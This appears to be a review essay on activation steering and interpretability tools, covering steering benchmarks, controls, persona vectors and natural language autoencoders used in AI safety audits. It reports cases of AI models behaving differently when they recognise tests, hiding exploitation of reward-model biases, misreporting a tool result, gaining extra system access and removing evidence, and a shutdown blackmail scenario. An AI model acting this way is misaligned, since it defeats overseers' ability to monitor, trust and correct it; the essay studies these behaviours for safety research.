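| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained for steering only | 0.026 | 0.912 |
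| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting clearly won the steering test, but for interpretability the comparison between detection and steering matters more. The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst steering vectors. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Park's example of gender and French had shown how the best probe and the best steering vector can differ, and here they differed across hundreds of concepts. A control classifier that used only word counts came within three points of the best probes, so most of the detection scores could come from vocabulary.

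Prompting no longer always wins. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a version of steering whose strength depends on the token:

new h = h + α × ReLU(w · h + b) × v

The bracketed term is a probe that sets how much of v to add. When the method was applied at every layer and trained to imitate the effect of a prompt, it outscored prompting by 0.871 to 0.731 on one AxBench test with the smaller model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on one with the larger model. However, the smaller model's answers also became less relevant. On a separate test of following formatting instructions, the best steering method beat prompting in two models and scored lower in the other two, by as much as 14 points.

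They also showed how much the choice of vector matters. In the larger model, a constant vector at a single layer scored 0.322 when it was a difference of means and 0.903 when they trained it to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes. So the weak result for differences of means in AxBench reflects the limits of that estimate more than the limits of adding vectors in general.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) similarly defended sparse autoencoders. They labelled features by matching them with tags that users had given to posts on question-and-answer sites, such as Stack Exchange's cooking forum, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. This brought autoencoders close to LoRA's score on AxBench, though still behind prompting. But their method keeps only the best-matching pairs of feature and label, whereas AxBench fixes the concepts first and tests each method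 on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That hardly matters to someone choosing a tool, but it means that losing to a prompt is not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested the hypothesis more directly. If a steering vector encodes a concept, the feature for that concept should be among those a sparse autoencoder finds in the vector. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Either the vectors don't contain the concepts or the autoencoder's features and labels are wrong. The results of Korznikov's team make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

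### Following the meaning or the letter

CAA builds and tests its vectors with lettered answers, so a higher score could come from a change in the model's judgment or from a push towards a letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects using NormBank, a collection of social norms that classifies behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef.

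They built vectors that pushed from one label towards another, such as from taboo to expected, in four models. While building them, they always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Then they froze the vectors and changed only how the model could answer:

| Condition | Possible answers | Mean standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A = taboo, B = normal, C = expected | 4.94 |
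| Reversed | A = expected, B = normal, C = taboo | 0.00 |
| Direct | the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" | 5.49 |
| Opaque | "dax", "blicket" and "wug", which the prompt defines as taboo, normal and expected | 4.71 |

The effect is how much the steering vector raises the target answer's log-probability relative to the other label's, minus the rise caused by a random vector of the same length. Gao and colleagues standardised it by dividing its average over the test items by its standard deviation. A value of 4.94 therefore means the vector moved nearly every item the intended way. The standardised effect measures consistency within one format, so the 5.49 for words doesn't mean a larger shift than the 4.94 for letters.

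If the vector pushed only towards the meaning, reversing the letters would make no difference, and if it pushed only towards letters, it should have no effect on the words and the invented words. The results fit a mixture of the two, with the effects of meaning and letter adding together in the original format and opposing each other in the reversed one. The zero is an average over twelve combinations of model and label pair. The vector still pushed towards the intended meaning in six to eight of them and away from it in the others.

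Gao's team also tried the other four ways of assigning the letters. In all five new assignments, the push towards the old letters was stronger than the push towards the meaning. The original effect was 4.63 in log-probability. In the new assignments, the push towards the old letters ranged from 3.00 to 4.13, and the push towards the meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

Like Linzen's reversal of analogy questions, this test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the score stays the same. Gao and colleagues don't cite Linzen, so they rediscovered the idea. C always stood for "expected" in the training prompts, so the letter became part of the vector, just as gender had become part of White's smile vector. White's remedy worked here too. When Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six assignments of letters to meanings, the preference for the old letters shrank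 in every model, and in two of them it became a preference for the meaning.

The strength of the letter effect depends on the task. In a dataset that labels actions as bad, ok or good, the vectors' effect matched the meaning in all five new assignments of letters to labels, although that experiment also used different layers and steering strengths. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the effect matched the old letters in three models and the meaning in Qwen.

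Even steering that affects the meaning may not affect the model's judgment. Gao's team gave the steered models pairs of contexts like the engineer's and the chef's, and found that steering didn't make them better at ranking the two correctly. A fixed vector can make "expected" more likely for both without helping the model distinguish them.

Finally, they tested published CAA vectors for Llama 2 on open questions, which the model answers in its own words. Three language models scored the answers from 0 to 10, and human raters largely agreed with the scores. The hallucination vector worked on both multiple-choice and open questions. The refusal vector shifted the model strongly toward refusals on multiple-choice questions but didn't increase refusal in its written answers (−0.13). The sycophancy vector made the written answers more sycophantic (+1.11) but didn't raise the multiple-choice score.

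### Random vectors and other controls

Several controls in current steering papers have a counterpart from the years of analogy tests:

| What could explain the score | Control for analogies | Control for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any vector would do | Linzen's nearest neighbour, with no offset | a random vector of the same length |
| The sign makes no difference | Linzen's opposite direction | subtracting the vector |
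| The examples don't share a relation or property | Fournier's shuffled pairs | a vector from shuffled labels |
| The answer format does the work | allowing the question words as answers | new letters for the same answers |

Fournier's shuffling tests whether each word matches its own partner, while shuffling the labels mixes the two groups and so tests whether the vector depends on a real difference between them.

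*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared CAA with three controls: random vectors, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. CAA moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all three controls stayed near zero. This rules out general disruption as the cause, but the paper notes that it doesn't show that the vector is the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

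For some properties, a steering vector has a much larger effect than a random one. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered a small Qwen model from English to Chinese, and 99.4% of the characters it wrote were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. In the opposite direction, the language vector cut the share of Chinese from 89% to 0.1%, while the random vector left it at 86.6%. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma towards explaining things with analogies. The steering vector raised the paper's main score to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22.

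Random vectors sometimes have an effect too, however. In the experiment with Astra, one slightly raised Qwen's score. *GEMS* (2026) added random vectors to a model in 18 conditions and counted how often the probability of certain groups of words rose. It rose in 10% to 76% of cases, depending on the condition, and the shift was statistically significant in four conditions. The real vectors raised the probability in about 77% of cases on average, and all six results were significant. A single random vector could therefore have looked like a success or like a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a fair control needs many of them.

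How the random vectors are chosen also matters. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector drawn evenly from all directions is nearly at right angles to the directions the model uses. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that deleting a concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept about 2,500 times as much as deleting a random one. The paper warns against reading this ratio as the size of the effect, because the random baseline mainly reflects the number of dimensions.

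Gao's team used a stricter control. They identified a few directions, between 4 and 16 depending on the model, along which small changes most affect the choice between A, B and C. In Mistral, eight such directions contained 10.9% of the CAA vector's squared length. A vector pointing in a random direction in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would have, on average, 8/4,096 of its squared length there, or about 0.2%. Averaged over all four models, this small part of the CAA vector produced 96% of its push towards the old letters.

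So they drew new random vectors inside this small space, matching the natural variation of the activations and the length of the part of the CAA vector that lies there. These vectors changed the model's answer probabilities almost as much overall as the real part did (0.091 against 0.103). But they pushed the model towards the old letters by only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the real part. This tougher control shows that random changes can affect the answers a good deal, which an evenly drawn vector would not have revealed, and that the CAA vector differs in the direction of the change.

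### What a model says and what it does

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether a vector that makes a model describe itself as a risk-taker also makes it take risks. They built vectors in nine ways from four kinds of material: instructions to take risks in a specific game, the model's own choices in that game, descriptions of risk-loving people, and general personality profiles that never mention risk.

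They added each vector to four models in two settings. In the first, the models played games in which turning over another card, or pumping up a balloon further, can win more or lose everything. In the second, they answered questionnaires that psychologists use for personality and risk-taking. To compare the settings, the team divided each effect by the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors of the same length. Only effects above 3.5 of these units counted:

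| Source of the vector | Median effect on games | Median effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The vectors from descriptions and profiles never beat the random control in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and game, but they beat it in 31 of 40 cases on the questionnaires. Vectors from the model's own choices showed the opposite pattern. Increasing the steering strength didn't change these results.

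Only the vectors built from instructions seemed to affect both, and much of that effect came from the instructions' wording. "Flip as many cards as possible," for example, is about large numbers as well as risk. The team built twelve vectors for such cues and removed them from the steering vectors. Afterward, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on the games, while the vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%.

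Even the successful vectors don't seem to represent risk-taking in general. A vector built from choices in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other. A researcher who had studied only one of the games could easily have called it a risk vector.

The two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles, so Kocielnik's team could combine them. Adding a vector that moved behaviour to one that moved self-reports shifted both the same way in 91% of cases. When the team reversed the sign of the self-report vector, the models described themselves one way and acted the opposite way in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. This shows directly that auditing a model by asking it about itself can give a wrong picture of how it acts. Similarly, bias scores for word vectors were unreliable predictors of what programs would do with the vectors.

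### How far the volume control works

If a vector's length represents intensity, increasing α should strengthen the same effect. In practice, this holds only over a limited range. In AxBench, stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction, and at the earlier layers the concept also began to fade beyond a certain strength. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 critique, had argued that many papers either didn't measure such damage or used measures that understated it.

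*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) studied vectors for mathematical concepts. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, 48 of 53 vectors moved the measured presence of their own concept in the intended direction at a low strength. At about four times that strength, the measure no longer followed the direction of steering, and some vectors made the model write little except connecting words, such as "So Therefore Then Let". Random vectors didn't reduce the model's writing to connecting words.

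These failures may occur because too large a push produces an activation unlike any the model has had before. In November 2026, Hewitt showed that a stronger push can also produce a different, orderly behaviour.

In his first experiment, he trained a single vector v together with four strengths. At each strength, v makes the model do a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and none of the other three. In the second experiment, he trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer for their own task but whose sum v₁ + v₂ steers for an unrelated third task. The first result contradicts the half of Olah's definition that treats intensity as scaling, and the second contradicts the half that treats composition as addition.

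Hewitt used common language models and common steering goals. He found the vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them to make the desired responses more likely while penalising other changes to the model's predictions.

A few artificial neurons are enough to produce both effects. Let t be the distance that steering moves the activation along v, and let a later layer compute

ReLU(t − 1) − 2 ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 3)

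The combined output of this group of neurons is zero until the steering strength t reaches 1, rises to 1 at t = 2, then falls back to zero at t = 3 and stays there. A behaviour that depends on this output therefore appears only at medium strength. With four such groups, each active over a different range of t, steering along a single direction would produce four behaviours at different strengths.

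For the second effect, let x and y be the amounts of v₁ and v₂, and let three behaviours depend on

ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y − 1)

With v₁ alone, x = 1 and y = 0, so only the first neuron is active. With v₂ alone, only the second is active, and with both, only the third is. Real models contain many thousands of neurons that could combine in such ways, and Haider's team had already linked different concepts to different ranges of a single neuron's activation. The example shows that no unusual mechanism is needed, but not that Hewitt's vectors work this way.

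### Are trained vectors unnatural?

The obvious objection is that Hewitt's result may depend on how the vector was found. Gradient descent can choose every number in the vector freely, so it may find directions that the model never uses when it reads ordinary text. A difference of means at least comes from activations that the model produces. If so, the experiments show how the later layers respond to strange inputs, but they aren't evidence about the model's own features.

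Hewitt anticipated this objection but sees no reason to call differences of means or autoencoder features more natural than trained vectors, since an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object. He adds that trained vectors steer better and with fewer side effects. He writes that anyone who cares about the distinction should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist.

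His point about performance is only partly right. In AxBench, the vector trained for steering alone came last, far below the difference of means, while ReFT-r1 did much better than both. Heyman and Vandeputte's results also show that trained vectors can steer far better, but much depends on the training objective. In any case, steering well isn't evidence that a vector is natural, since an artificial one may steer better.

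He has a stronger case when he asks for a definition. Based on Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison, we could call a steering vector natural if it changes the activations roughly as a prompt asking for the same behaviour would. Researchers could apply this test to Hewitt's vectors at each of the four strengths. But ordinary single-layer steering did badly on it at the layer of the intervention, so anyone who rejects Hewitt's vectors for failing the test may also have to reject many of the vectors that people cite in favour of the hypothesis.

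Hewitt has refuted a common argument for the claim that features add and scale, which is that if adding v produces a behaviour, then v is how the model represents that behaviour. At one of his four strengths, v would pass a standard steering test for negative sentiment, and a random vector of the same length would presumably fail it. Calling v the negative sentiment direction would still be a mistake, because at another strength it does something else. He hasn't refuted the claim itself, because Olah's definition is about the features that a network uses, and Hewitt hasn't shown that his vectors are such features.

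The weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, survives, as Hewitt himself says. Srivastav's language vectors are good candidates because they work in both directions and in several model families, and far better than random vectors. The vectors for behaviour and self-report also mostly combined as hoped. The strong form, that all features are directions, was already in doubt before these experiments, partly because of circular features.

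Hewitt advises researchers to stop relying on linearity and to evaluate each intervention thoroughly. For steering, that means testing a vector at the strength people will use, and testing two vectors together even if each has passed its tests alone. He cites work by van der Weij and colleagues in 2024 and by Hong and colleagues in 2026 on how hard it is to steer for several concepts at once, so testing vectors together matters even when nobody has designed them to cause problems.

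## Directions in audits of released models

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered by increasing the activation of one sparse autoencoder feature. The feature was active for text and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In the paper behind the demonstration, Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times the highest value they had observed, and Claude wrote that it was the bridge.

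A single direction could thus dominate the behavior of a full-size commercial model. The experiment was weaker evidence about what the feature does at normal strengths, because ten times the observed maximum is far outside the range that the later layers usually receive. Anthropic has since used directions to look for faults in its models before release.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated the extraction of directions for character traits, which they called persona vectors. A researcher supplies only the name of a trait, such as sycophancy, and a short description. A language model writes pairs of opposite instructions and questions likely to bring out the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a grader discards answers that didn't follow them. The persona vector is the difference between the model's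 mean activations for answers with the trait and for answers without it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents these vectors as a tool for monitoring and controlling a model's character.

Chen's team also used them to measure what finetuning does to a model. If v is the vector for a trait, then

shift = (mean activation after finetuning − mean activation before) · v / |v|

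"Persona Vectors" finetuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on datasets that included bad medical advice and wrong mathematics. The further a model shifted along a trait's vector, the more strongly it showed that trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Comparing a model's activations on a dataset's answers with its activations on its own answers to the same questions could also predict the trait's strength before any finetuning.

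The vectors for other traits also predicted the changes, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, presumably because bad data makes several traits worse at once. Part of the high correlation may therefore reflect general deterioration. A developer also can't tell from a correlation how many harmful datasets the method would miss.

Measuring a shift along a fixed vector makes sense only if the vector keeps its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption, since vectors extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished model.

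Later in 2025, Anthropic used steering in its safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the auditors suppressed the model's representations of being in an artificial test, it misbehaved more in some evaluations, which suggested that it had behaved well there partly because it represented the situation as a test. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cited this work as an influence on his team in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

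### Turning activations into text

To steer against test awareness, the auditors first had to think of test awareness. A method from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, doesn't need such a hypothesis. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs, called an explanation. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that make a good reconstruction ĥ possible. The usual score is

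fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score zero, so the pair gets no credit for the component that all activations share. Anthropic's NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, because the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the explanations' ordinary meaning.

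The explanations often read like a train of thought because, before the main training, the verbalizer learned to imitate summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about". The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

Explanations also contain invented details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Anthropic's auditors therefore read the explanations for recurring themes and then look for other evidence.

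### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the auditors replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly named the language the model was about to use and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

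The auditors suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples of this. These examples are the strongest supporting evidence in the audit, because the search could have found none and the data exist independently of any interpretability method.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had computed the answer before calling the tool. The team checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was processing the problem,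 and it contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did. The explanations mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, which the team took to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the early calculation, but the explanations are the only evidence about intent.

An NLA can also produce a steering vector. You edit an explanation, run both versions through the reconstructor, and subtract the original's activation from the edited one's. In a toy experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. The edit didn't mention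 odd numbers, so the steering hadn't simply promoted the words of the desired answer.

### Measuring suspicion

The most widely reported finding concerned test awareness. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but one explanation contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure for ordinary conversations on claude.ai was under 1%.

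To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues verbalized 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if a grader flagged any of the resulting explanations. With 50 explanations per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The ordinary conversations serve as a control, and their low rate suggests that such errors alone don't explain the results. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had expressed openly, because the random tokens rarely fell in the relevant part of a long response.

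Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote prompts to sound more realistic. It also rose when they added a steering vector for being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. But rewriting a prompt also removes wording typical of tests, which the verbalizer might detect even if the model concludes nothing from it. The steering result is partly circular if the verbalizer read activations that contained the added vector, which seems likely. Even so, the difference in the measure between tests and real use helps auditors by showing which tests the model could be recognising.

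### Knowledge in the verbalizer

Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn a task instead of reading the answer from the network. A verbalizer is much more powerful than any probe they considered, and it has knowledge of its own. This matters for Anthropic's auditing game, in which an AI agent had to work out why a modified Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic had trained the model on documents about a fictitious study of biases in reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training), then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was.

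Agents with an NLA found this root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. However, the NLA didn't help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours. When agents could search the data that contained the fictitious study, they did well without the NLA.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the modified model, so its weights already contained information about the fictitious study. An auditor who only wants to know what a model has learned may not care whether a mention of the study came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights, but the difference matters for any claim about what the model was representing at a particular moment. One way to separate the two sources would be to give the same verbalizer activations from the unmodified Haiku and count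 how often its output still mentions the study.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers for a small open model, Qwen3-8B. In one, a prompt marked the right answers to 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square, then marked a wrong answer to the next. If Qwen got that question wrong, the researchers asked it again without the square to see whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then had to determine this from the autoencoder's explanation. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training. Scores on tests about mathematics and when a book was written rose and then fell even though the reconstructions kept improving, so better reconstruction does not guarantee a better audit.

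Auditors also need to know whether an NLA adds anything to reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested whether several activation-based methods, including NLAs, could help predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None improved on reading the transcript alone.

### Checking a direction with generated text

A more direct check is to run text through the model and see whether it produces the activation in question. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write such text. For a direction v, it writes a passage x and receives the reward

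s(v, x) = the largest cosine between v and the activation of any token in x

The unchanged original model computes the activations, so anyone with access to it can repeat the measurement without a judge or a trained reconstructor. For the comparison with other methods of matching activations, the team first centred v and the activations.

They tried the method on steering vectors in Qwen3.6-27B. A language model read eight texts for each vector and chose the vector's concept from ten descriptions. The table shows how often it was right, in per cent:

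| Source of the texts | Differences of means (334 concepts) | Trained vectors (119 behaviours) |
|---|---|---|
| Text generator | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| NLA | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Search of 10 million tokens | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Untrained generator | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Generated texts for a different vector | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The last two rows are the kind of control that researchers recommended in the older probing literature, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues cite Belinkov's review of that literature. These controls show that the judge couldn't guess the concepts from the general style of the generated texts alone.

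A passage that activates a direction shows only one way to activate it. Descriptions of autoencoder features that a language model wrote from generated passages covered 38% of the real passages that activated the features, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. The generator failed to activate about 11% of features in eight attempts each, and it did especially badly on features for positions in lists and tables.

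It also failed to identify one kind of hidden trigger, a limitation that matters for audits. The team planted triggers in the model and gave the generator the directions that detected them. The generator named the trigger's theme in 69% of its texts for triggers such as "Norway" or "violin", but it never named the code when the trigger was a three-digit code.

### From audits to production monitors

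On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it now puts safety applications first. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Such tools are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda and Lewis Smith, had announced a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

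Lindsey also argues that the need has become more urgent, because reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The original NLAs write about 500 tokens for each activation, so verbalizing every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and verbalizing the average. Averaging helped reveal that Qwen had made up a result, because signs of the fabrication were present throughout the passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the reply.

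When a monitor flags nothing, the result is also hard to interpret. The blog post *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but as warning that failure to do so "tells us little".

### What outsiders can check

Researchers running a laboratory test know the answer because they planted the problem, but the test covers only the kinds of problem they chose. An audit of a real product can find faults that nobody planted, such as the mistranslated training data, and trace them to their source. An audit's claims about a model's beliefs and intentions are harder to test. Bazzani and Mossing mention an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gained extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. The explanations described this as an attempt to avoid detection. Anyone with the logs can check that the model removed the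 evidence, but there is no record of its motive to compare with the explanation.

Anthropic published several failures of the method. For example, steering the end of a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time. But the paper doesn't report how many hypotheses suggested by the explanations were refuted by further investigation, so readers can't tell whether the Russian case is typical or the best of many. For this reason, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing on random or complete samples and reporting negative cases. Fraser-Taliente's team sampled tokens at random when measuring test awareness, but had no comparable procedure for choosing its case studies.

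Outside replication is difficult because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights or activations, but it has released code and trained NLAs for open models. *VERS* (2026) repeats the method on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and compares steering by edited explanations with steering by a difference of means. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the approach to differences between activations. These studies can test the method but not Anthropic's findings about Claude. The follow-up work also has close ties to the company. Mossing works at Anthropic and helped write the original NLA paper, and two Anthropic researchers advised De Schamphelaere's team. Outsiders can send Claude the prompt from the odd and even numbers experiment, but Anthropic reports that the original behaviour doesn't seem to replicate through its public interface.
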